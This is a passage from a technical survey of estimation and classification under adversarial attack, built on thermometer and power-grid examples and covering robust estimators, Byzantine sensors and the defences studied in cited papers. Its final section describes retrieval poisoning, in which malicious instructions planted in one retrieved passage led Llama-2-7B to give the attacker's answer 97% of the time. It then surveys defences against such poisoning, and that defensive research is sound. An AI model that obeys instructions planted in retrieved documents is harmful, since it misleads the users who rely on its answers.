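The lowest error in these formulas is the error of the best estimator, and the best estimator depends on the attack. In the Gaussian model, however, the defender needs to know only the attacker's budget, not the exact attack.

Consider a defender who multiplies the average of the ten readings by a fixed factor c. An attacker with budget D can shift the average by √(D/n) in root mean square, and does the most harm by shifting it in the direction in which the estimate is already wrong. So the worst root-mean-square error is the error without an attack plus c√(D/n). With a = σ = 1 and D = 2.5:

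| Estimate | Factor c | Error without attack | Worst error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 0.100 | 0.666 |
| Best for clean readings | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.572 |
| Best for the worst attack | 0.753 | 0.118 | 0.518 |

The last figure equals a² cos²(φ − ψ), the lowest error that any estimator can reach against the information-minimising attack. So a defender who multiplies the average by 0.753 has an error of at most 0.518 against every attack within the budget, including a constant shift, which removes no information. The information-minimising attack forces an error of at least 0.518 on every defender, so neither side gains by learning the other's choice. The guarantee raises the defender's error by about 30% when there is no attack.

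The optimal factor falls as the budget grows and reaches zero at D = na². At that point, the defender's best strategy is to ignore the thermometers and report the expected temperature.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering*, proved a similar result for a broader adversary, which can replace the joint distribution of signal and observation with any normal distribution within a certain distance of it. That distance is the smallest root-mean-square movement of outcomes that turns one distribution into the other. The best estimator and the worst distribution again form an equilibrium, and the estimator is linear apart from a constant. In an example with signal variance 1 and noise variance 0.1, the worst distribution has a more variable signal and larger noise that is negatively correlated with the signal. The estimate shrinks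 toward a constant as the permitted distance grows. An attacker who can only tamper with a room's thermometers is more limited, because that doesn't make the room's temperature more variable.

Without a jammer, nonlinear rules may outperform linear ones if the source or the noise is not Gaussian. In *Optimal Jamming Over Additive Noise*, Akyol and Rose found that the best jammer removes this advantage whenever possible, by choosing interference that makes linear rules optimal for both transmitter and receiver.

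A defender can undo a fixed change it knows about, so an attacker who wants to beat a fully informed defender has to use chance or hidden knowledge. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) extends the minimum-information attack to agents that learn by trial and error. The attacker falsifies the rules by which the agent's environment seems to respond, choosing at random among several false versions, under a limit on average cost. In the paper's example, a country sends drones to find out whether its opponent has a strong air defence. The opponent tosses a coin to decide whether to use an air defence against all the drones or none, whatever defence it really has. Even if the first country knows about the coin, it still considers both possibilities equally likely afterwards.

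A single coin toss determines what all the probes encounter, so extra probes add no information. This is the blind, coherent attack from the thermometer model, with enough power to erase everything.

In a small numerical example with two possible environments, Lu and colleagues found that such an attack made the agent lose about 44% of the reward it could have earned. To do that much damage, an attacker who minimised the information needed a budget of 0.7285, about 2% more than the 0.711 needed by one who maximised the damage directly. In the Gaussian model, the two aims coincide exactly, because the lowest error is a function of the information.

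### Attacks that the readings do not reveal

A real attacker has to consider the risk of detection as well as the power of the attack. Researchers on electricity grids have included both in the minimum-information attack. A grid operator estimates the state of the network, such as the voltage angles at its nodes, from many measurements of power flows. *Stealth Attacks on the Smart Grid* (Sun, Esnaola and colleagues, 2018) models an attacker who adds random numbers to these measurements without knowing the state. The attacker minimises the mutual information between the state and the attacked measurements, plus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attacked and normal measurements. The divergence serves as a penalty for detectability because it is a standard measure of how easily a statistical test can tell two distributions apart.

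For every λ of at least 1, the optimal attack has covariance (1/λ)HΣHᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the state and H converts states into measurements. The attacker can produce it by drawing a random false state with covariance Σ/λ and adding the measurements that state would produce to the real ones. For thermometers in one room, this means adding the same random number, with variance a²/λ, to every reading. However many thermometers there are, their readings then provide less than ½ log₂(1 + λ) bits about the temperature, which is half a bit for λ = 1 and one bit for λ = 3. The total power of this attack is na²/λ, so it grows with the number of copies, but in Sun and colleagues' model only detection limits it.

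The attacker needs to know how the grid is wired and how its state usually varies, which it can learn from past data, but it doesn't need to know the sensors' noise level. In simulations on standard test grids with 30 and 118 nodes, a larger λ made detection less likely and left the operator more information. Strong correlation between the state variables helped the attacker, especially in the larger grid. When Sun and colleagues gave the attacker a slightly wrong operating point for the grid, the attack destroyed less information, but the chance of detection hardly changed.

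Comparing the thermometers with one another does not expose such an attack, because the attacker adds the same number to every reading, so their differences stay the same. The only trace is that the room's temperature seems to vary more than it should. A blind attacker cannot avoid leaving this trace, because independent noise always adds variance.

The tangent attack in the drawing shortens the arrow for S, so the readings vary less than normal. An attacker who can see the readings can avoid this trace by rotating the arrow without changing its length, which gives each attacked set of readings exactly the same distribution as a clean one. With ten thermometers and D = 2.5, an attacker who knows U and the errors can raise the lowest error from 0.091 to 0.502 this way, compared with 0.518 for the best unrestricted attack. An attacker who sees only the readings can raise it to 0.286, compared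 with 0.298 without the restriction. Erasing all information without a trace requires D = 15.4 rather than 10.

No test on a single set of readings can detect either attack. A defender who keeps records might detect them, because real temperatures change gradually from hour to hour and the attacker would have to imitate that too. Otherwise, the defender needs a thermometer that the attacker cannot reach.

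## Classifying from many copies under attack

Often we only need to classify a temperature, as when the alarm in a cold store has to determine whether the freezer has failed. Suppose the air is μ degrees above a reference temperature if the freezer has failed and μ degrees below it if the freezer is running, and that these two classes are equally likely. The source variable U is the air temperature minus the reference temperature, so it is either +μ or −μ. Each of n thermometers again shows U with independent Gaussian error of standard deviation σ.

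The average still contains all the information that the readings give about U, and the class whose temperature is closer to the average is more probable. So without an attack, the best rule is to report a failure if the sum of the readings is greater than zero.

We can write the error rate using the normal distribution function Φ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is below z. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16 and Φ(−2) ≈ 0.023. If the freezer has failed, the sum of the readings has mean nμ and standard deviation √n·σ. Zero is √n·μ/σ standard deviations below that mean, so the alarm misses the failure with probability Φ(−√n·μ/σ). By symmetry, a false alarm is just as likely when the freezer is running.

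An attacker who knows the true state pushes the readings toward the other one. A total budget of r allows a shift of r/√n on every copy, which moves the sum by √n·r. A per-copy budget of t moves it by nt. The error rates become

Φ(−(√n·μ − r)/σ) for a total budget r,

Φ(−√n·(μ − t)/σ) for a per-copy budget t.

With μ = σ = 1:

| Copies n | No attack | r = 1 | t = 0.5 | t = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
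| 1 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 0.0013 | 0.023 | 0.067 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 0.0000003 | 0.00003 | 0.006 | 0.84 |

Extra thermometers help a great deal in the columns for r = 1 and t = 0.5, and make things worse in the last.

These figures assume a hard limit on the perturbation's length. If only the average squared length is limited, an attacker who can see the readings does far better by perturbing only the cases that need the smallest change to flip. With an average squared length of 1, this attacker makes the sign rule wrong 28% of the time with nine copies and 9.5% with 25, compared with 2.3% and 0.003% under the hard limit of r = 1.

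### Why no other rule does better

No rule, not even a neural network trained on millions of attacked readings, can do better here than the sign of the sum. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives a short proof. Against any rule, the attacker can subtract t from every reading when the freezer has failed and add t when it is running. The alarm then receives readings centred on +(μ − t) or −(μ − t), with the same noise as before. Telling these apart is an ordinary classification problem with no attacker, and its lowest possible error is Φ(−√n·(μ − t)/σ). Under its worst attack, every rule therefore has at least this error, and the sign rule has exactly this error. The same argument with a shift of r/√n covers the total budget.

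The attacker moves the two classes toward each other until they meet at t = μ, or r = √n·μ. From then on, the readings have the same distribution whether or not the freezer works. The attacker in the estimation problem could erase all information at the same point, since U now has variance μ² and the budget needed to erase all information there was D = na².

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, had reached the Gaussian result with a method that works for any two classes of data. Suppose t = 0.5, and a thermometer shows 0.3 in a store whose freezer has failed and −0.5 in a store whose freezer is running. The attacker can turn both readings into −0.1. Whatever the alarm does at −0.1, it is wrong in one of the two stores. Matching up as many such pairs as possible therefore gives a lower limit on the error, and Bhagoji and colleagues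 proved that some rule always attains this limit.

They also computed the limit for 2,000 images from each of two classes in three standard image collections. Networks trained on adversarial examples did worse than the limit, and the gap widened as the total budget grew. Part of that gap may be impossible to close, because the limit applies to those particular images and a rule that had memorised them could reach it.

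With two classes, choosing the answer at random doesn't help either, because some deterministic rule is always among the best, according to a result cited in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026). But in the paper's own three-class example, the attacker can move an input from any class to the same point, where the best rule picks each class with probability one third.

### Beyond the threshold

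In the last column of the table, the attacker can move each reading by 1.2 degrees, but the classes are only 1 degree from the mark. The average reading in a store with a failed freezer is then centred on −0.2. With one thermometer, noise still pushes the reading above zero 42% of the time and sets off the alarm. With 25 thermometers, the noise in the average is five times smaller, so this happens only 16% of the time and averaging leaves the defender worse off.

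A defender who was sure the attacker would always shift readings by 1.2 degrees could reverse the rule and be right 84% of the time with 25 copies. But the attacker could instead shift every reading by exactly 1 degree, and then no rule beats a coin toss. Beyond the threshold, the lowest error rate a defender can guarantee is one half, however many copies there are, and the defender can achieve it by ignoring the thermometers.

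How large an attack can the alarm withstand if its owner accepts an error of 5%? Since Φ(−1.645) = 0.05, the answer is r = √n·μ − 1.645σ in total, or t = μ − 1.645σ/√n per copy. With μ = σ = 1:

| Copies n | Total budget r | Per-copy budget t |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 1.36 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 3.36 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 8.36 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 98.4 | 0.98 |

Fewer than three thermometers miss the 5% target even without an attack. The total budget grows like √n, while the per-copy budget rises toward a limit of μ. Withstanding a per-copy budget of t = 0.5 takes 11 copies, t = 0.9 takes 271, and t = 0.99 takes about 27,000.

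Redundancy helps more with classification than with estimation, where a smaller shift is enough to spoil a more precise average. In classification, the gap between the classes is fixed at 2μ, so extra precision makes the alarm harder to fool.

### Many weak copies or one strong sensor

Without an attacker, 100 thermometers with μ = 0.6σ classify exactly as well as one with μ = 6σ. In both cases the classes are twelve standard deviations of noise apart, and the error is about one in a billion. If an attacker can shift each reading by up to 0.6σ, the 100 weak thermometers become useless, because that is enough to move each one's mean reading to the mark. The single strong one still errs only about once in 30 million cases. Dan and colleagues use this comparison to show that clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness.

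The two systems would not differ under a total budget. They differ because the per-copy budget penalises evidence spread thinly over many inputs.

Real systems often mix strong and weak inputs. Dan and colleagues' formula for a weighted sum shows how much the attacker gains from each input. The sum's distance from zero is Σw_iμ_i, where w_i is the weight on reading i and μ_i is its strength. The attacker can subtract up to t·Σ|w_i| under a per-copy budget t, or r·√(Σw_i²) under a total budget r. Dividing the remainder by the noise in the weighted sum gives the argument of Φ.

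If the attacker has a per-copy budget t and the copies' errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to (μ_i − t)/σ_i², and zero for any input with μ_i ≤ t. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) calls this soft-thresholding the means. Suppose one thermometer in the middle of the store has μ = 2 and 25 others by the door each have μ = 0.4, all with σ = 1. If t = 0.5, the best rule ignores the other 25.

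| Rule | Error without attack | Error at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean readings, uses all 26 | 0.2% | 24% |
| Best under attack, uses only the strong one | 2.3% | 6.7% |

The weak thermometers provide as much clean evidence as the strong one, but they make the alarm more than three times as easy to fool. So there is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and no amount of training data removes it.

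Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, showed when the trade-off vanishes. They assumed equally likely classes, independent errors and an attack budget of t per copy. The best rule for clean data is then also best under attack only if every input that carries any signal carries the same amount, and that amount is at least t. They found this symmetry "unimaginable to hold in practice", which is surely true for the pixels of a photograph, but copies of one quantity have it by construction. They also showed that, for small budgets, a robust rule loses clean accuracy only in proportion to the square of the budget.

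A total budget raises a different problem, because it lets the attacker concentrate on one instrument. Take ten thermometers with μ = 1, nine of them with σ = 1 and one with σ = 0.1. Standard statistics gives the precise one 100 times the weight of any other, which makes it a cheap target. With r = 1.5:

| Weight on the precise thermometer | Error without attack | Error at r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
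| 100 times the others | practically zero | over 99.9% |
| 2.6 times the others (best under attack) | 0.006% | 3.0% |
| Same as the others | 0.04% | 4.0% |

The middle row uses a formula from *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026), which derives it much as the earlier papers do. The weights are μ_i/(σ_i² + τ), where τ is zero without an attack and rises with the attack budget. When τ is large, differences in noise matter little, and the weights are nearly proportional to the signal μ_i. In this example, a plain average comes close to the best rule and doesn't require knowing the budget or the noise levels.

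### When one class is rarer

Freezers do not fail half the time. If the failure has probability π, the alarm should ask for stronger evidence before it goes off, and Dobriban and colleagues found that an attack raises the bar further. For a per-copy budget t, the alarm should go off when the average reading exceeds

qσ²/(2n(μ − t)), where q = ln((1 − π)/π).

When the budget r is a total, r/√n replaces t. The attack has the same effect as moving the classes closer together, which weakens the evidence and makes the base rate count for more. In one of the paper's examples, with a single reading, μ = σ = 1 and π = 0.2, a budget of 0.5 doubles the cut-off from 0.69 to 1.39.

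| Rule | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean readings | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Best under attack | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Never report a failure | 20% | 20% |

Under attack, the rule that is best for clean readings does worse than having no thermometer. The best robust rule does only slightly better than never raising an alarm, and it does so by missing most failures.

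Extra copies largely remove this problem because the cut-off has n in its denominator. With 25 thermometers and t = 0.5, the two rules err 0.52% and 0.48% of the time under attack. The cut-off can still be large for an attack close to the threshold, where μ − t is small.

Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues noticed that the raised cut-off can increase a robust rule's error on clean data when the classes become slightly unequal. For copies of equal strength, this happens once t is more than half of μ. Without an attacker, a known imbalance between the classes always makes the problem easier.

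Adding a third class does more damage. Suppose the alarm must tell whether a store is too cold, normal or too warm, at −1, 0 and +1 degrees, all equally likely. Without an attack, 25 thermometers with σ = 1 give an error of 0.8%. Neighbouring classes are 1 degree apart instead of 2, so an attacker with a per-copy budget of 0.5 can make them indistinguishable. The best rule with two cut-offs then never reports "normal" and is wrong about 34% of the time. Without the normal class, the error under the same attack is 0.6%.

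Dobriban and colleagues showed that this change can be abrupt. A band of readings classed as normal is useful only if it is too wide for the attacker to push every reading out of it, so a tiny change in how common the normal class is can make the band disappear. They conjecture that no more complicated rule improves on two cut-offs, but could prove this only in some cases.

### When the means are unknown

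The sign of the sum requires no knowledge of μ, σ or the attacker's budget. If the copies really are alike, the defender only needs to know which direction means failure. (Deciding whether the thermometers are worth consulting at all does require a guess at t and μ.)

Inputs of unequal strength are harder to handle because the defender must estimate each strength from labelled examples. Dan and colleagues proved that with d inputs and N examples, the extra error from this estimation is of order d/N, multiplied by a factor that shrinks quickly as the separation between the classes after the attack grows. No method can do substantially better. Ordinary classification has the same error rate when the classes are equally far apart, so the attacker makes learning harder only by bringing the classes closer.

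The effect can still be large. In one setting Kumano analysed, a single example is enough to get within a fixed distance of the lowest clean error, but getting equally close to the lowest error under attack takes a number of examples proportional to √d.

More data also doesn't help a defender who learns the wrong rule. One of Dan and colleagues' simulations has 50 inputs with σ = 1. One input has strength 1.1 and the other 49 have strength 0.1, exactly the attacker's per-copy budget. The best rule under attack ignores the 49 weak inputs and errs 16% of the time. A defender who learns the best rule for clean inputs errs 20% of the time under attack, however many examples they learn from.

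Kumano showed that simplified versions of the transformers behind language models can learn to resist attacks during training and apply this to new tasks. The models read a few labelled examples of a new task and classify the next input without further training. If their original training included attacked inputs, they approach the lowest possible error under attack on new Gaussian tasks, given only clean examples. Models trained only on clean inputs fall short even with unlimited data, unless the most accurate rule on clean inputs is also the most accurate under attack, as it is for equally noisy copies of one quantity.

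### Beyond the worst case and the Gaussian model

Requiring a rule to withstand every allowed perturbation may be too strict. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers a rule that may fail for a small fraction ρ of the perturbations within a total budget. The classes again move toward each other, but by less than r, because most perturbations largely cancel out in the sum. With 100 copies and ρ = 1%, the shift is less than a quarter of r.

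Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's answer but not the score that a perfect classifier would compute from the same input. No consistent attack exists against a classifier that outputs the sign of the sum, because a perturbation that doesn't change the sum can't change the answer. The shifts described above succeed by changing what even a perfect classifier would conclude.

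A badly weighted rule is open to both kinds of attack. If the alarm gives one thermometer a weight of 2 and another a weight of 1, the attacker can lower the first by a degree and raise the second by a degree. The plain sum stays the same, but the weighted sum falls by a degree. Vilucchio and colleagues showed that when the weights are randomly misaligned, and the attacker's budget and the typical length of the input are held fixed, such an attack becomes almost certain to exist as the number of inputs grows. Extra copies then give the attacker more ways to exploit errors in the weights.

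*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) tracks training on attacked examples from two Gaussian classes step by step, under a total budget. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, drop the Gaussian assumption and require only that the probability of each class vary smoothly with the input coordinates. In the worst case, the error an attack adds depends on the coordinate along which that probability changes most abruptly. Greater smoothness along the other coordinates speeds up learning but does not change how the added error grows with the budget. Even a defender who knows the true distribution cannot avoid this error.

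## When the attacker controls only some of the copies

An intruder who controls three of ten thermometers has a copy-count budget of q = 3. The intruder can make those three show any temperature, while the other seven keep working. The harm depends mostly on whether the defender can tell which thermometers were altered.

### Exact copies

Suppose the thermometers have no errors, so every untouched one shows the true temperature. As long as one is untouched, any altered reading differs from it, so the defender can detect the tampering. Detecting q alterations therefore takes n ≥ q + 1 copies. An attacker who controls all n can set them to the same false value without being detected.

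Correcting the alterations takes more copies than detecting them. If n ≥ 2q + 1, at least q + 1 thermometers show the true temperature and at most q show any one false value, so the defender can take the most common value. If n = 2q, the attacker can leave half the thermometers at 20 degrees and set the other half to 25. The defender would see the same readings if the room were at 25 and the attacker had set the first half to 20, so no rule can be right in both cases. With ten thermometers, the defender can detect up to nine alterations and correct up to four.

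*Linear system security* (2017) extends both rules to sensors that measure different things. It defines a security index δ, the smallest number of sensors that an attacker must alter to escape detection. To prevent correction, the attacker must alter at least δ/2 sensors. For n copies of one quantity, δ = n. In the paper's example, a system with seven sensors has δ = 5, so the attacker must alter five sensors to escape detection and three to prevent correction. The seven sensors could each measure a different weighted sum of three unknown temperatures, chosen so that any three sensors determine all the temperatures. A false set of temperatures can then agree with the true set on at most two sensors, so the attacker has to alter the other five.

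### Known and unknown locations

Now let the thermometers be noisy again. If the defender knows which q of them the intruder reached, the best response is to ignore those. The rest provide

½ log(1 + (n − q)a²/σ²)

bits about the temperature, and nothing the attacker does to the altered instruments can reduce this. With a = σ = 1, losing four of ten thermometers lowers the information only from 1.73 to 1.40 bits.

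The defender does much worse without knowing which copies the attacker controls. Suppose the attacker controls five of the ten thermometers, invents a second room with a random temperature, and makes the five show plausible readings from that room. Even if the defender knew which readings belonged together, but not which group was real, the best estimate would lie midway between the two groups' estimates. Its mean squared error would be 0.58, compared with 0.17 for a defender who knew which five to ignore.

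Yi and colleagues also studied an attacker who controls only some of the variables. In their Theorem 4.1, the source consists of m independent Gaussian parts, the system observes each part exactly, and the attacker may change k of them at will. They give the information that survives as

½ log((2πe)^(m−k) · P),

where P is the product of the variances of the untouched parts. This is wrong. An exact observation of a continuous quantity reveals infinitely many digits, so the information is infinite if even one part is untouched. The mistake lies in a step of the proof that takes the differential entropy of a variable, given its own exact value, to be zero. For a continuous variable it is minus infinity. The printed formula also gives different answers in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and for a single untouched part with variance 0.01 it gives about −1.3 bits, although mutual information is never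 negative.

The theorem becomes correct if noise of variance σ² is added to every observation. The surviving information is the sum of ½ log(1 + σ_i²/σ²) over the untouched parts, where σ_i² is the variance of part i. The paper's advice to attack the parts with the largest variances still holds. But the theorem doesn't cover redundancy, because the parts are independent sources, like single thermometers in m different rooms. Altering one thermometer destroys all the system's information about that room, and the system can't detect the change from the other thermometers.

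### The mean and the median

The breakdown point of an estimate is the fraction of copies that an attacker must control to push it arbitrarily far. One copy is enough to do this to the average, however many copies there are, but the attacker needs half of them to do it to the median. With fewer than half altered, the median always lies between the lowest and highest unaltered readings.

The attacker can still move the median within that range. The most efficient way is to take thermometers that read below the median and set them very high. If a fraction β of all the readings moves up in this way, the new median lies where a fraction ½ + β of the original readings were below it. With many thermometers, the shift is

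σΦ⁻¹(½ + β),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For β = 0.1, this is 0.25σ. An attacker who has to choose the instruments before seeing what they show wastes some changes on thermometers that already read high, and the shift is then only σΦ⁻¹(1/(2 − 2β)).

| Altered fraction β | Shift, instruments chosen after seeing the readings | Shift, instruments chosen beforehand |
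|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25σ | 0.14σ |
| 20% | 0.52σ | 0.32σ |
| 30% | 0.84σ | 0.57σ |
| 40% | 1.28σ | 0.97σ |
| 49% | 2.33σ | 2.06σ |

When there are many thermometers and the defender has no prior knowledge of the temperature, no other estimate has a smaller worst-case shift. Suppose this shift is s, and one room is 2s warmer than another. An attacker who changes a fraction β of the readings in the colder room can make the whole set look like an even mixture of readings from both rooms. An attacker who changes the same fraction in the warmer room can produce the same mixture. The defender can't tell which room the readings came from, so any estimate is off by at least s in one of them.

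The median is less precise than the average when nobody attacks. Its error variance is about 1.57σ²/n, so it needs about 57% more thermometers to match the average's precision.

If the attacker controls a fixed fraction of the copies, adding more doesn't help beyond a certain point. An attacker who controls a tenth of a million thermometers can still shift the median by 0.25σ. If the attacker controls a fixed number q, the shift is about 2.5σq/n, which shrinks faster than the median's random error of about 1.25σ/√n. The two are equal when q is about half of √n, or 5 thermometers out of 100 and 50 out of 10,000. The q a defender can tolerate therefore grows in proportion to n if the estimate only needs to stay within some fixed distance of the truth, but only in proportion to √n if the defender wants the full precision of a large system.

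### Voting between two classes

The cold-store alarm has to decide whether the temperature is μ above or μ below the reference. Suppose each thermometer casts a vote according to the sign of its reading. An untouched thermometer votes correctly with probability Φ(μ/σ), which is 0.84 when μ = σ. The vote fails once the attacker can turn a fraction

Φ(μ/σ) − ½

of the thermometers, or 0.34 in this case. With a hundred thermometers, about 84 vote correctly, and the attacker has to turn about 34 of them. By the argument with the two rooms, no other rule can tolerate a larger fraction when there are many thermometers, because at this point the attacker can make both classes look the same.

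With 25 thermometers and μ = σ, voting errs 0.003% of the time when nobody attacks, about a hundred times as often as the sign of the sum. When the attacker controls five thermometers, voting errs 3.5% of the time. An attacker who controls just one thermometer can make the sign of the sum wrong whenever they want.

*Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) analyses this attack for inputs of unequal strength. Its classifier multiplies each input by its weight, drops the k highest and k lowest products, and adds up the rest, where k is the number of inputs that the attacker may change. In one example, there are d inputs, each with noise variance 1 and signal 1/√d, so the clean error stays at 16% however large d is. If the number of changed inputs is below √d by a factor that grows like the logarithm of d, the attack has almost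 no effect. If it is above √d by such a factor, no rule does better than a coin toss. The square root appears for the same reason as it did with the median, because each input's signal here is as small as the random error of the average.

They also found that the classifier should sometimes ignore its best input. In another example, one input has a signal of d^(−1/3) and the rest have about d^(−1/2). With a million inputs, and leaving out constants and logarithms, a rule that uses the strong input withstands about 100 altered inputs, while a rule that ignores it withstands about 1,000. The strong input is the most rewarding target because the attacker can completely change any input it chooses. Under a per-copy budget, by contrast, the alarm did better to ignore its weak thermometers.

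### Checks that compare copies

A median limits the harm from false readings, and a consistency check can detect them. A common check adds up the squared differences between the readings and their average. For ten thermometers with σ = 0.5, this sum averages 2.25 and exceeds 4.2 in one clean set out of twenty. If the attacker raises q of the n readings by t, the sum grows by q(1 − q/n)t² on average.

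Suppose the attacker wants to add no more than 2 to the sum. An attacker who controls one thermometer can shift the average reading by 0.15 degrees, about as much as its random error. Controlling five allows a shift of 0.45 degrees, and controlling nine allows 1.3. With all ten there is no limit, because the attacker can shift every reading equally. The check therefore works well against a small minority of altered thermometers. When more than half are altered, the untouched readings become the outliers, and the check flags the wrong thermometers.

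Electricity grids face the general form of this problem. The operator compares each measurement with the value that the estimated state of the grid would produce. An attacker can add to each measurement the amount that a false change in the state would produce, as in the stealth attack of Sun and colleagues. The estimate then shifts by the false change, but the differences between the measurements and their expected values stay the same.

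Grid operators already had methods for finding bad measurements, including several that err together. *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that an attacker who knows the grid's configuration can put arbitrary errors into certain state variables without setting off those methods.

The attacker has to control every meter that would register the false change. In a room with n thermometers that is all of them, but in a power grid it can be very few. Suppose three substations are joined in a triangle, with a meter on each line. The power flow on a line depends on the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends, so a false angle at one substation affects only the two lines that meet there. The attacker needs to control only the meters on those two lines, however many extra meters are on the third.

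### Systems that change over time

Readings taken over time can provide redundancy that a single set of readings lacks. Suppose three sensors measure the position of a cart rolling at constant speed, and a fourth measures its speed. In a single snapshot, an attacker can falsify the speed undetected by altering one sensor. Over several seconds, the position readings also reveal the speed, so the attacker must alter all four sensors to falsify it undetected. Falsifying the position while keeping the speed correct still requires altering only the three position sensors, so the security index is 3. The defender can therefore detect two altered sensors and correct one.

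*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) works out how many attacked sensors such a system can tolerate. It also finds that when a system acts on its estimates, as a controller steering the cart does, estimating the state and stabilizing the system under sensor attacks are in some sense equivalent. A designer can therefore connect an attack-resistant estimator to an ordinary control law.

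As with exact copies, the state can usually be recovered only if the attacker controls fewer than half the sensors. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) proposes a method meant to work even when the attacker controls more than half. It requires the system to be s-sparse observable, meaning that the remaining sensors still determine the state after any s are removed. This condition can't be sufficient against every attacker. Five exact thermometers in one room are 4-sparse observable, but if the attacker sets three of them to the same false temperature, the readings are the same as if that temperature were true and the other two thermometers were false. Recovery with more than half the sensors compromised is possible only if the false readings don't agree with one another. For example, if three of the five thermometers all show different values, the two that match are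 convincing evidence of the true temperature.

Researchers call sensors under an attacker's full control Byzantine. Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, studied 20 sensors that reach a decision by repeatedly averaging values with their neighbours. Their readings are centred 2.5 noise standard deviations from the cut-off. If an attacker adds 27 to two of them, the average moves by 2.7 and the whole network settles on the wrong answer. To counter this, Kallas discards measurements beyond a threshold before averaging. The attacker can respond with a change small enough to stay within the threshold, so Kallas treats the choice of threshold and the choice of attack as a game. In one setting, the attacker's payoff at equilibrium is 0.018 when a tenth of the 20 sensors are under attack and 0.110 when a fifth are.

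Real sensors also disagree when nobody is attacking them. A roadside camera may miss a pedestrian behind a bus, for example. In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) criticise Byzantine models for assuming perfect perception. Their system estimates what each participant in a simulated city network should have seen, compares that with the participant's report, and updates a trust score over time. It identified compromised participants with nearly 90% accuracy and removed 94% of the tracking error added by the attacks. Since the system measures trust partly by agreement with other trusted participants, a coordinated majority should still be able to mislead it.

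### Poisoned documents

Many chatbots and search engines use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using retrieved documents. If several documents contain the answer, they serve as copies of it, and an attacker who plants a false document controls one of the copies. The model usually reads all the documents together, which can be as fragile as taking a plain average.

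Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, planted malicious instructions in one of ten retrieved passages. Llama-2-7B then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of a set of questions about current events. Their defence, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. One version keeps only the keywords that occur often enough across the separate answers, and it reduced the attacker's success rate to 12%.

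For multiple-choice questions, the system combines the answers by majority vote. If the leading answer among the untouched passages is ahead by more than q votes, an attacker who adds q passages can't overturn it. With one malicious passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers to up to 71% of multiple-choice questions and up to 38% of questions with short free-form answers. They could guarantee none when five of the ten passages were malicious.

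The number of useful copies is usually smaller than the number of documents, because some of the ten passages are irrelevant and the model answers "I don't know" to those. The useful passages have to outnumber the malicious ones, so if only three of the ten are useful, three malicious passages are too many.

Later defences look for agreement among the documents in other ways:

- Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, have a second model check which of the separate answers contradict each other, and keep the largest set of documents without a contradiction. If the checker is perfect, this recovers exactly the untouched documents as long as they are in the majority, which is the rule for exact copies again. If it makes mistakes, their proof covers attacks on at most a fifth of the documents.
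- Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, measure how each document changes the internal state of a separate language model, and discard documents far from the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others.
- Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, compare all possible groups of a few documents and pick one close to more than half of the other groups.

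Grouping documents reduces the number of poisoned ones the method can tolerate, because each poisoned document contaminates every group it belongs to. Tan and colleagues' guarantee requires that more than half of the groups contain no poisoned document. Ten documents form 45 pairs, of which 28 stay clean if two documents are poisoned, but only 21 if three are. They form 120 groups of three, of which 84 stay clean with one poisoned document, but only 56 with two. So pairs tolerate two poisoned documents and groups of three tolerate one, while single documents would tolerate four. On one standard set of questions with a fifth of the retrieved texts poisoned, the method still answered 71% correctly and gave the attacker's answer only 1% of the time.

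Quan and colleagues varied how many of ten retrieved documents were poisoned. With one or two, the attack succeeded less than 14% of the time. With about four or more, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one, so it failed slightly before the theoretical limit of one half. They also kept one poisoned document and retrieved more documents alongside it. On one set of questions, the attacker's success rate fell from 5% with eight documents to 1% with sixteen, but on another it stayed between 5% and 10% with no clear trend, so extra copies helped less reliably here than with thermometers.

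All of these defences assume that the attacker controls few of the retrieved documents. Xiang and colleagues think this is reasonable for web search, because an attacker is unlikely to take over all the top results, and Shen and colleagues note that search engines have spent decades fighting manipulated rankings. The assumption is weaker for a database that anyone can edit. Someone who can add one false document there can usually add ten, and retrieving more documents then leaves room for more false ones.

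## When copies do not count as separate

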